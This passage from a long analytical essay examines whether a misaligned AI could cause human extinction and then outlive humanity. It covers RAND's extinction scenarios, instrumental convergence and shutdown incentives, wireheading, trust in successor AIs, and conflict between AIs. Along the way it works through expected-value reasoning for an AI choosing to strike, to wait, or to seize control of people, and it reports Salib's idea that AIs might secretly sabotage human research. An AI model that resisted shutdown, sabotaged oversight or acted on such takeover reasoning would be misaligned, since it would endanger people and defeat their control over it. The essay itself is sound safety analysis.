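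The last requirement is clearest in the case of disease. The AI's hardest task, reaching isolated survivors, would come after most of the people who maintain it had died. By then, according to the report, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". If it did, hundreds of thousands of people might be left in a world with no working AI, which would be neither an AI victory nor joint extinction.

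AI Impacts treats dependence on people as a reason for an AI not to attack, and an AI that doesn't care about surviving can ignore that reason. But dependence can also make an attack fail, because an AI can't hunt for survivors once its computers lose power. On RAND's account, even a suicidal AI that used a pathogen would probably fail, unless it had first learned to run without people.

Greenhouse gases seem to be an exception. An AI could manufacture them over several years while people still ran the power stations, then release them all at once. The gases would keep heating the planet for centuries after the AI stopped working. According to The Sociable, the RAND report's minimum capabilities for this scenario are large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of causing extinction. Survival without human maintainers isn't among them, which is hard to reconcile with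 Vermeer's statement that an AI would always need all four capabilities. Of RAND's three scenarios, this is the one in which the extinction of both humans and AI looks most plausible.

Combining methods would also leave less to do after society collapsed. The report notes that a pathogen might not have to be more than 99% lethal if somebody also launched nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres. An AI that used both would have to last until the launch, but perhaps not much longer. The report adds that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, which might kill everyone who was left.

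The RAND team concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of its scenarios unless somebody intended it. That conclusion covers only the means the team examined, which don't include MIRI's scenario of self-replicating machines overheating the planet with no intent to kill anyone.

The Existential Risk Observatory made a similar criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It said RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also thought RAND had used the wrong threshold, because those who seize power seldom do so by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people, or roughly one in 8,000 of the country's population. An AI that took control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace.

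A reader replied that RAND had deliberately asked only about techniques for killing everyone, and that controlling people does not make nuclear weapons any more capable of doing that. The Observatory answered that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, or have a small group build weapons without telling them what the weapons are for.

If the Observatory is right, a threatened AI could also take control and keep people at work until it had replaced them, an option that the strike-or-wait model leaves out. Suppose this gives the AI a 30% chance of surviving long term, compared with 5% if it kills everyone now and 4.5% if it waits. It should then take control, and it would want most of its workforce alive. An AI that could release a pathogen but couldn't make anyone obey it would still have to choose between striking and waiting.

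## The case that an AI need not care whether it survives

The strike-or-wait model assumes that the AI wants to survive. Boudry, in an essay for Human Progress, denies that an AI must want to, and several philosophers have criticized the reasoning behind the assumption. Most of them accept that survival would be useful to many AI systems, but doubt that we can infer much from this about what those systems would do.

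### What random goals would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires, and that unless her designers planned carefully, we should treat those desires as a random draw from all possible ones. He then asks whether we could still predict anything about her choices. He calls an option convergent if she is more likely to choose it than if she picked at random. With three options, that means a probability above one in three.

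He finds no such bias towards survival. In a one-off decision between two options with different expected results, infinitely many desires favour each one. If Sia's only goal is to die and she can do it now, she has no reason to protect herself. If her only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

Gallow does find that Sia would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or could give her more options later. These leanings can be slight. Suppose she can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random values, which is rarely very high. It is the best option about 29% of the time, compared with 35% for each certain outcome.

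The bias towards preserving desires protects the AI's goals, but not necessarily the machine that has them. The bias towards later choices comes closer to a bias towards survival, because an AI that has shut down for good makes no more choices. But Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes keeping options open from making them as likely as possible to stay open. An AI with a 90% chance of running next year could raise this to 99% by building a spare power station. It might have later choices whether or not it builds the station, so this bias gives it no reason to build. Much of what an AI would have to do to outlive humanity is improve its odds in this way.

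A one-off decision is a poor test of whether survival is useful, because survival is useful for letting an agent act later. Gallow also examines series of decisions, but acknowledges that some of his results depend on which decisions Sia faces.

A better reply is to consider specific kinds of goals instead of drawing goals at random. *The Veto Variable* points out that if a goal requires an AI to operate for some period, shutting the AI down early makes it less likely to achieve the goal. This is true however rare such goals are among all possible goals. If MIRI is right about what companies want from AI, such goals will be common in practice. But they give an AI a reason to survive only until the period ends, and the argument doesn't show how much the AI would sacrifice to survive that long.

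Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a qualified defence of convergence. He concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but may not predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. It predicts more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. An AI that could take over the world's industry would be such an agent, but one that had a pathogen and couldn't make anyone obey it might not be.

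### Useful, but at what price?

Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He argues that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that a superintelligence like Sia could get useful things with few drawbacks is assuming something about her desires.

Thorstad separates three claims that writers often treat as one. The first is that something, such as power, would help many agents achieve their goals. The second is that many agents would pursue it. The third is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. For example, more money would help Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for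 AI-caused catastrophe needs the third claim, and he thinks the usual arguments support only weaker claims.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad argues that even if survival serves one of an agent's goals, it may not serve those goals taken together. An AI might want to finish a proof, which requires it to stay on, and also to respect people's wishes, which may require it to switch off. We can't predict whether it would stay on without knowing how much it cares about each goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly criticises convergence scenarios for imagining an agent with one overriding goal, when real agents have to compromise among many values.

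Having many goals doesn't by itself make an AI more willing to accept shutdown, since each goal might give it another reason to keep running. The AI would need a goal that favors accepting shutdown, such as concern for people, and that outweighs its reasons to keep running. The reply to Thorstad is therefore that a misaligned AI might lack such a goal or give it too little weight.

Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. To be catastrophic, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or care so much about something else that it could outweigh that loss. Suppose an AI values continued human control at 1,000 points and each star it encloses at one point, however many it encloses. It would give up human control for 1,001 stars. If it valued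 all the stars together at no more than 500 points, it would never make the trade.

Thorstad doubts that training would produce such extreme values by accident. He admits that simple systems have learned bizarre goals. For example, one system trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he expects broader training to make such mistakes rarer. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understood what people want, but much weaker evidence about how a more powerful system would act if its goals conflicted with theirs.

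The distinction between understanding and caring also matters for Thorstad's account of shutdown requests. His dog prefers to eat disgusting things on walks until it is told to drop them, and then it prefers to obey. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep running until someone urgently asked it to stop. The request would be evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an AI that cared about people's wishes would also have a direct reason to comply. But an AI that didn't care about disasters or people's wishes would learn only that someone was about to switch it off.

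Thorstad also objects to counting the goals that favour staying on. Suppose that designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an AI can never leave and where it can only count sheep in different ways. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most goals favour going there. Either an AI will enter Dreamland, which makes it easy to contain, or it will recognise that the sheep-counting states are much alike and treat them as it would treat being off. In the second case, we can no longer predict what it will do by counting states.

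A defender of the theorem could answer that states outside Dreamland differ in ways an AI is more likely to care about. That seems reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about which goals AI systems will have, and the count was supposed to work without such an assumption.

The extension by Krakovna and Kramar has a related weakness. They treat all goals that fit an AI's training as equally likely, however those goals rank situations the AI has never met. Thorstad argues that, on this assumption, learning not to steal garden snakes would not make an AI any less likely to steal an albino snake. Real systems apply much of what they learn to new situations. He accepts that developers might still need to include more shutdown requests and catastrophic risks in training, because an AI can't generalise well from very little experience of them.

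Some philosophers have questioned what it means for survival to help an AI's goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts are adequate. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely. This account needs a baseline, which could be how likely the goal would be if the agent did nothing, or how likely it was before the action. The coffee robot doesn't need to choose a baseline, because it only has to compare the chance of coffee if it stays on with the chance if it doesn't.

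### Whether an AI would keep its goals

Even the bias towards preserving desires, which Gallow accepts, can be disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to your ends) from ends-rationality (choosing your ends for good reasons). Instrumental convergence relies on means-rationality. They argue that an agent can drop a goal without violating means-rationality, because the agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

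In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day but never presses the button, and on the second day she doesn't finish the wall because she no longer wants it blue. On the paper's account she was never irrational, because she worked towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

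The critic thought her decision not to press the button was irrational, because she still wanted a blue wall when she made it and knew she wouldn't get one unless she kept wanting it. The paper anticipates this objection. It accepts that throwing away a means you will need is normally irrational, but makes an exception when the means is the goal itself, because you no longer have the goal by the time the failure comes. The critic replied that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not you still care when the failure comes.

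The critic seems right about the kind of agent that worries MIRI. Write *V*₀ for the goal an agent has now, *V*ₜ for the goal it will have at time *t*, and *s*ₜ for the state of the world at that time. An agent could maximise either of two sums:

- Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ), which scores the whole future by its present goal.
- Σ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ), which scores each moment by the goal it has at that moment.

Suppose a machine makes ten paperclips a day and has ten days left. It can keep making paperclips, or make today's ten and then turn into a machine that wants to bake cakes. The first option yields 100 paperclips and the second yields ten, so a machine that judges both by its present goal of maximising paperclips will choose the first. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* argues more generally that an agent fixated on maximising a function will never knowingly choose to alter that function.

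An agent of the second kind would want to adopt a goal that is easy to satisfy, such as wanting the world to be as it already is. That would be wireheading, or tampering with its own measure of success instead of achieving what the measure stood for. An agent that cared only about today would be indifferent, since it gets ten paperclips either way.

Southan later explained that the paper claims only that dropping a goal isn't irrational and doesn't predict what AI systems will do. He found it plausible that they would protect their goals for other reasons, such as because they resemble people. But he noted that this argument would concern AI systems somewhat like those we know, whereas instrumental convergence is supposed to apply to a completely alien superintelligence too.

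The paper's argument is about goals, but if it worked, it would seem to apply to death as well, because a dead agent has no goals. If Marian took poison on the first night, she would never fail at a goal while she still had it. Yet if all she wanted was a blue wall, taking the poison would be an obvious mistake. This is a reason to doubt the argument, unless its defenders can explain why losing a goal by dying differs from losing it by changing one's mind.

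### Goals that give no reason to last

Some agents would have no reason to survive even if every objection to instrumental convergence failed. Martin, Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that a simple change to an agent's rewards can make it seek death instead of avoiding it. Their idealised agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and tries to maximise the total, giving less weight to later rewards. Death brings no rewards, so it is worth 0. Life is almost always worth more, so the agent avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes each step of life worth between −1 and 0. Death is still worth 0, which is now the best score available, so the agent seeks it.

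Suppose that each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before. A plan that earns 0.6 at every step is then worth 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6, and a plan that earns 0.3 is worth 3. Subtracting a constant from every reward gives:

| Subtracted from each reward | Value of the better plan | Value of the worse plan | Value of death | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | The better plan |
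| 0.5 | 1 | −2 | 0 | The better plan, but death if only the worse is available |
| 1 | −4 | −7 | 0 | Death |

In every row, the better plan scores three points more than the worse one. As long as the agents had no opportunity to die, they would behave identically, and an engineer watching them could not tell which one would choose to die if it could.

The result depends on death staying at 0. If designers also assigned −1 to each step the agent spends switched off, death in the bottom row would be worth −10, and the agent would again avoid it. The result also assumes that agents maximise reward, which Turner doubts trained systems do. Still, it shows that two equally intelligent agents can rank all the ways of living identically yet have opposite attitudes to death.

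Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that supports a similar point without relying on rewards. Under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to stop anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. Designers who want an AI that does neither have to avoid giving it either preference.

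The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have proposed building AI systems that want to be shut down. People could get such an AI to do useful work by offering to shut it down in return. If it became powerful enough to escape their control, it would switch itself off. One danger is that it might threaten people to make them shut it down sooner.

Another problem is that the AI might want to stay off. An AI whose goal was never to run again would have a reason to destroy every stored copy of itself, and perhaps to stop anyone from making new ones. It would not want to survive, but people could still threaten its long-term goal. An AI that wanted only to be off by tonight, and didn't care what happened afterward, would avoid this problem.

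Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, have tried to train agents that don't care how long they run. As Thorstad explains, such an agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length. If it is going to run for an hour, it prefers a productive hour to an idle one, but it has no preference between an hour and a year. Cullen's team tested this on small grids where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. They scored its neutrality as

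−Σ *p*(*l*) log₂ *p*(*l*),

where *p*(*l*) is the probability that the game has length *l*. With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if the agent makes them equally likely and about 0.47 if it makes one of them 90% likely. They scored its usefulness by comparing the coins it collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents did almost as well as possible on both scores.

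Thorstad objects that neutrality wastes opportunities. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and nine in a long one. An ordinary agent lengthens the game and gets nine. A neutral agent lengthens it half the time and averages five, yet both score perfectly for usefulness. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail for evasion, but forgets that paying makes jail less likely.

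*Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) proposes an AI that places no value on its own continuation beyond what that contributes to its goal. But the pi machine already meets that definition, and it would still resist shutdown. Mao also proposes preventing the AI from treating its own existence as something it can change when it plans how to achieve a goal. That restriction might work, but it could make it hard for the AI to notice that it was about to cut off its own power.

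### Would an AI that didn't need to last kill everyone?

Dependence on people can't deter an AI without long-term goals from killing everyone, but AI Impacts replies that such an AI would also lack the usual reason to do so. On the standard account, an AI kills people because they might one day shut it down, build a rival or use resources it wants. For example, an AI that wants only to deliver milk by noon has no reason to care who controls the world's factories next year.

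This is a strong reply. Killing everyone would be an enormous project. RAND's greenhouse-gas scenario, for example, would probably take years of manufacturing. An AI whose goals ended at noon would have no reason to begin. For an AI acting on its own initiative, longer-term goals make a plan to kill everyone more worthwhile, but they also tend to give the AI more reason to make sure it can run afterwards.

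However, the reply fails if an AI's goal will be settled before its machines stop. Suppose its goal will be settled within a day, and its computers would run for three days after everyone died. A power failure on the fourth day wouldn't matter to it. If it had a 40% chance of success with people alive and a 50% chance if it attacked them, it would attack. But it would have to kill everyone, or nearly everyone, within hours, using weapons that already existed. It would also need a goal that people everywhere threatened. If the threat came from one office, locking the office door would be easier and more likely to work.

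This exception becomes less far-fetched as machines become able to run unattended for longer. An AI with a two-year goal might have time to prepare an attack. If its data centre could then run without people until the two years were up, its dependence on people would give it no reason to hold back, even if the machines would later fail without human upkeep.

An AI that didn't care how long it ran might also ignore its dependence on people, even if it valued what it could do in a long life. Suppose it can collect 10 coins in a short life or 100 in a long one, and killing everyone would free enough resources to raise these figures to 12 and 120. Killing everyone would cut its chance of a long life from 90% to 5%, because nobody would be left to maintain it. An AI that maximizes its expected number of coins would spare people, since it expects 91 coins if it does and about 17 if it doesn't.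 An AI that compared only lives of equal length would find that killing everyone brings more coins whether its life is short or long, so it would seem to prefer killing them unless it had some other reason not to. Designing an AI not to resist shutdown could therefore remove one of its reasons to spare the people who keep it running.

The reply also doesn't cover long-term goals that need no upkeep. Suppose an AI wants the Earth's night side to stay dark for the next thousand years. People keep turning on lights, so their extinction would serve the goal, and no machine would have to keep working afterwards. A clearer example is an AI that values destruction for its own sake, which might want to survive only until the last person was dead. Either goal would give an AI a long-term reason to kill everyone but no long-term reason to survive. Developers have no reason to give an AI either goal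 deliberately, and the philosophers' arguments don't show how likely training is to produce one by accident.

People could also supply the motive for killing everyone. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine small groups with this aim. Some members want to punish humanity for genocide or environmental damage, some want to end human suffering or make way for AI, and some see killing everyone as the ultimate display of power. The groups rehearse the attack with their AI systems in a detailed simulation of the world until they have removed the likely points of failure, then carry it out. The AI need not have any goal beyond completing its current instructions, since its users would do the long-term planning.

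Their taxonomy also includes a war in which nobody intends extinction. Governments program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines. Each retaliation triggers another, and the drones keep fighting as the people in their own countries die. RAND's team would doubt that such a war could kill everyone unless someone intended it. But the drones could fight it without any reason to want humanity gone or any interest in what happened afterward.

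AI Impacts' reply is strongest against an AI that has short-term goals and acts on its own initiative, because such an AI has little to gain from killing everyone and usually has easier ways to get what it wants. The reply fails against an AI that values extinction itself or serves people who do.

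## The case that an AI could want to last and still fail

Suppose an AI wants to last and no longer needs people. It runs its own power stations, mines and chip factories, and everyone who might have switched it off is dead. It has outlived humanity, but it might still end within a few centuries through an accident, a mistake of its own or a fight with another AI.

### Small risks over long periods

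If an AI has the same chance *r* of failing permanently in every year, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. With a risk of 0.1% a year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a century, but only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000.

| Yearly risk of permanent failure | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
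| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An AI with a constant annual risk of failure would need to keep that risk to about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Its chances would be much better if the risk kept falling. An AI that starts with a 0.1% annual risk and halves it every century has about an 82% chance of never failing, because the risks of all later centuries add up to no more than the risk of the first.

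If the annual risk of destruction falls too slowly, an AI is still unlikely to survive in the long term. Suppose the risk in year *t* is 1/*t*, so it is 0.1% in year 1,000 and 0.01% in year 10,000. An AI that has reached year 1,000 then has only a 10% chance of reaching year 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of reaching year one million.

These figures assume that we know the risk, which we don't. If there is a 50% chance that an AI has removed every cause of failure, and a 50% chance that it still faces a risk of 0.1% a year, its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 50%. The average of these two risks is 0.05% a year, but a steady risk of that size would give it less than a 1% chance of lasting that long. Forecasts about the far future therefore depend less on an AI's average risk than on how likely it is to remove its risks almost completely.

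### Bugs, breakdowns and doubts

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, list ways in which an AI that had taken over the world might halt, but say that this "seems to be a low-probability event". They therefore think the danger of AI failures will peak before an AI gains global power and decline afterwards. They give no figure, though, and even a small chance of halting in each century could make halting likely over a hundred centuries.

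Some of the failures on their list are ordinary computer faults on a larger scale. If an AI depends on one central computer, the decay of a single atom could flip a bit in the description of its goal. Complexity makes faults harder to find, because the number of states a system can be in grows much faster than the system does. A device with only 300 on-off switches has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could test them all. Each time an AI rewrites its code, it may add new bugs, and while it restarts, it may lose control of its surroundings. It may also carry "sleeping" bugs that its first programmers left by accident and that appear only once the system has grown far larger than they imagined.

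Parts of an AI could also turn against the whole. Turchin and Denkenberger report that a rule that copied itself caused the failure of Eurisko, which they describe as the first self-improving AI. They also imagine a "father" AI that builds and tests a "child" AI, then decides to delete it, but the child resists. Distant machines would be especially hard to control, because an order would take more than four years to reach a colony around even the nearest star, and the colony might no longer be obedient by then.

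A superhuman AI could probably guard against much of this with backups and a "safe mode", as the two authors acknowledge. Even if the AI that took over failed completely, a population of AI systems might survive it, because robots could go on working without supervision.

An AI might also fail for philosophical reasons. It might notice that no observation can prove a goal is worth pursuing, conclude that its own goals are arbitrary, and stop. Or it might decide that the universe already contains infinite value, so nothing it does changes the total. I find this the least convincing part of the list. Stockfish plays chess at full strength without any proof that winning matters. An AI would be vulnerable only if it were built to drop any goal it couldn't justify. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves think this failure is most likely in an AI that can modify its own goals.

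They also overstate Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, inferring from it that nobody can predict whether an AI will halt. Turing proved that no single method gives the right answer for every possible program. Engineers can still prove that many particular programs will keep running, and an AI that wanted to last could restrict its most important machinery to such programs. It could also add a timer that restarts any part that stops responding.

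### An AI that deceives itself

Wireheading could end an AI's useful activity without any fault in its hardware or code. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study it with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between an agent and the rest of the world. The agent can program the box to alter its own observations. An agent that seeks reward can set the box to report the maximum reward at every step, whatever is really happening.

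The agent doesn't even have to be sure that such a box exists. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that it does, and let *m* be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it would get without using one. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step, because the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box is real. Not using it is worth at most *pm* + (1 − *p*). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

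*p* > 1/(2 − *m*).

If honest work earns half of the maximum reward, the agent stops doing honest work by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box is real.

Ring and Orseau consider three other agents. The first seeks a goal defined by what it observes, so it uses the box to make it look as if the goal has been achieved. The second tries to predict its observations, so it uses the box to make them predictable. The third tries to learn as much as it can, and has no lasting use for the box because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself.

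A wireheading AI would not necessarily sit and enjoy its reward until its machines broke down. Ring and Orseau's wireheading agents ignore the world when they are immortal, because they have nothing to lose by it. When the world can overwrite an agent's code, the reward-seeker's behavior changes completely. In a simplified case, the agent can see the true state of the world alongside its fake reward, and the only danger is that something replaces it with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. The agent then gets full reward for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so if it knows how its world works, it behaves just like an agent whose sole aim is to survive.

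A wireheading AI of this type would have a good reason to repair its power stations. The agents that seek goals or predictions are worse off, because they have to replace their view of the world with an invented one and so can't see threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might find a safe place first and then use the box, but that would help only while the place stayed safe. For example, an AI that had thirty years of spare parts and never looked outside again would not know when they ran out.

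Even the reward-seeker could fail if it didn't look far enough ahead. In the model, it adds up its rewards over a fixed number of future steps and ignores everything later. Suppose it counts the next five years, its power station will fail in year 20, and a new one takes ten years to build. It has no reason to start building until year 15, when the failure first falls within the five years it counts, and the new station wouldn't be ready until year 25.

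A pure desire to survive may also lead an agent to stop exploring and miss something it needs to know to survive. Ring and Orseau describe a world in which an action once made the agent's code disappear for a moment. A survival agent that thinks this will happen again never repeats the action, so it never finds out if the danger has passed.

The usual remedy for wireheading is to have an agent value the state of the world, as represented in its model, instead of its inputs. An agent that wants a reservoir to be full then gains nothing by making the gauge read full. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this approach but grants that the agent's model has to be accurate. In the paper's example, someone who thinks a pistol is a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The remedy removes an AI's motive for deceiving itself, but the AI can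 still be mistaken.

### Building a successor it can trust

An AI that wants to last will probably want to become more capable, so that it can deal with threats it can't yet handle. But the more capable AI that results might not share its goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI should fear a more capable one for the same reasons that people should. His example is an AI that maximises paperclips and builds a more powerful system to collect the world's steel. The first AI sees its mistake when the new system begins to take apart the first AI's computers.

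Salib thinks that giving the successor the same goal can fail as a precaution, even when the copy is perfect. If the original wants to maximize the number of paperclips *it makes itself*, its successor will want to maximize the number *the successor* makes, and the two will compete for metal. He expects such self-centred goals to be common, because training normally rewards a system for what it does, not for what happens elsewhere.

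Suppose instead that both AIs are trained on a single function that counts every paperclip either of them makes. The first AI may still not have learned the goal that its training rewarded. If it earned its rewards by bending wire, it might have come to value bending for its own sake. If it then trains a successor on the same function, the successor may discover that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, and come to value casting. The successor would score higher on the function, but it would be a disaster by the first AI's values because it would use up metal that could have been bent.

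The bending AI can't simply copy its real goal into the successor. Its designers wrote the function in a few lines of code, but the goal it learned is spread over billions of numbers that neither people nor the AI can read. Salib thinks this makes the AI's problem about as hard as ours. He predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would understand the danger before they could solve it, and would choose not to improve themselves until they had solved it. He adds that they might secretly sabotage human research to stop people from building something better.

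*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. It suggests they might learn to edit their own weights, or design a new type of AI that they can understand. Both views could be right if Salib's applies to AIs that can't yet read their own goals and the supplement's applies to AIs that can.

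An AI could also improve in ways that seem to leave its goals unchanged, such as by running the same program on faster chips. Salib accepts that this is less risky but thinks some risk remains. A copy of a human brain that ran thousands of times faster would find the physical world unbearably slow and might soon care about different things. The AI also couldn't count on undoing a bad change because, as Salib noted in a discussion of his argument, an AI whose goals had shifted would want to keep its new ones.

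An AI that acts only once it has proved that the action will serve its goal faces a further obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. Suppose an AI that requires such proof wants to hand over to a successor that works in the same way and uses the same rules of proof. It can't check every proof the successor will ever find, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. Because both use the same rules, this would also be a guarantee about the AI's own proofs.

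Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules out such a guarantee. Logicians write □φ for "there is a proof of φ". The theorem states that if a system can prove □φ → φ, meaning "if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true", then it can already prove φ. A system that could prove □φ → φ for every statement φ could therefore prove every statement, including 1 = 2, so its proofs would be worthless.

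The AI can still justify activating a successor that uses weaker rules than its own, but that successor can justify only a still weaker one, so reasoning power declines with each generation. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions that avoid this decline. Each gives an endless line of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of reasoning power. The paper also suggests a more modest solution, in which the successor may prove theorems but not act on them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief face the obstacle, and offers two that don't.

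These results are reassuring about successors that resemble their makers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder case, in which the successor is more intelligent than the agent that has to trust it. It also observes that an agent inside the world has no special access to its future self, which is just another part of its environment.

Trained systems don't act on proofs, so Löb's theorem may never be an obstacle for them. They would instead have to accept some chance of error with each successor, and that chance compounds as yearly risk does. If each successor has a 99% chance of keeping its maker's goals, the original goals have a 37% chance of surviving a hundred handovers.

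But a failed handover usually leaves an AI running. If the casting AI destroys the bending AI, the bending AI's goal is lost, but its lineage continues and humanity's successor on Earth is still a machine. The successor problem therefore mainly endangers an AI's goals. It threatens the survival of AI as a whole only if a successor damages the industry AIs depend on or ends up with goals that give it no reason to continue.

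### Rivals on one planet

An AI might also have to share the planet with AIs it didn't build. Turchin and Denkenberger think researchers have neglected war between AIs because most expect one AI to pull far ahead. The pair guessed in 2018 that about a hundred teams were trying to build human-level AI and that all were within two years of one another. If the teams' successes were evenly spaced, a new AI would arrive about once a week, which might not give the first one enough time to secure its lead. If an AI escaped, its owners might also run a second copy to hunt it down.

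Killing everyone would stop people from building more rivals. It would do nothing about those already running.

AIs with different goals need not fight, since war would waste resources that they could divide instead. Salib thinks they might cooperate better than people do, because they could prove their intentions by showing one another their code. But Turchin and Denkenberger, discussing an earlier version of this idea from MIRI, warned that an AI could fake the code it shows. An AI might also be unable to interpret another's code, for the same reason that it can't read its own goals. And each would have to worry that its rival's successors might not keep their agreements.

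A war between AIs would normally leave a winner. All of them would be lost only if the fighting destroyed something they all needed. Suppose two AIs each control half of the world's industry, and an industry smaller than 30% of the present total can't make all of its own parts. If each destroys half of the other's factories, both are left with 25%. They might still survive by combining what remains, but this would be hard to arrange just after a war, and both would be running short of chips while they negotiated.

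They could also do the damage without fighting. Machines can tolerate air that would kill people, but they need cooling, and Cotra has named heat and pollution among the threats to an AI economy. Suppose an AI economy started at about 20 terawatts, the power human civilisation uses now, and doubled its use of nuclear power every ten years. By a rough estimate, it would give off about 20,000 terawatts after a century, enough to warm the planet by roughly 10°C. Thirty years later it would give off more than the roughly 120,000 terawatts the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

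A single AI that wanted to last would foresee this, and could slow down, switch to solar power or move its industry into space. Several AIs might all foresee it and still carry on. Suppose there are ten, and each new power station brings its owner 3 units of benefit but does 10 units of damage, which all ten share equally. The owner gains 3 and loses 1, so it builds, and the group loses 7. Unless the AIs can enforce a limit, each will keep building for as long as these figures hold, though all would be better off if none did.

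### The argument for lock-in

The case for extreme durability has also grown stronger. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls its author's own discussion of societies that last for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy", and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the case in about forty pages. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can. The paper argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any goal, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue that goal competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

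Their argument is about how an institution could preserve information, carry out intentions and prevent disruption. Human institutions change partly because their founders grow old and die, and their successors have different values. An AI can be copied exactly, so it never has to hand over to a successor. It can use error correction to detect and repair damage to the copies, and keep backups so far apart that no local disaster reaches them all.

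Error correction could make the bit flip that Turchin and Denkenberger worry about a very minor threat. Suppose that an AI's goals and knowledge take up a trillion bits, and that each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would pick up about a million errors a year. If the AI keeps three copies and settles disagreements by majority vote once a year, an error gets through only when the same bit has flipped in two of them, which happens to about three bits a year. With five copies, one error gets through about every 100,000 years.

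Dispersal works in a similar way. If an AI has three independent sites, and each has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, all three will be destroyed in the same year about once in a million years. This assumes the survivors rebuild whatever is lost before the next year begins. If they never rebuild, there is about a 25% chance that all three will be gone within a century, and about an 86% chance within three centuries. So dispersal protects an AI for long only if the AI can also make new machines.

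The sites must also be independent. Suppose that all three run the same software, and that a flaw in it has a 0.1% chance each year of shutting them all down. The combined risk is then about 0.1% a year instead of one in a million, and the AI again has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Adding more sites with the same software would hardly help. Exact copying and error correction would preserve the flaw along with everything else.

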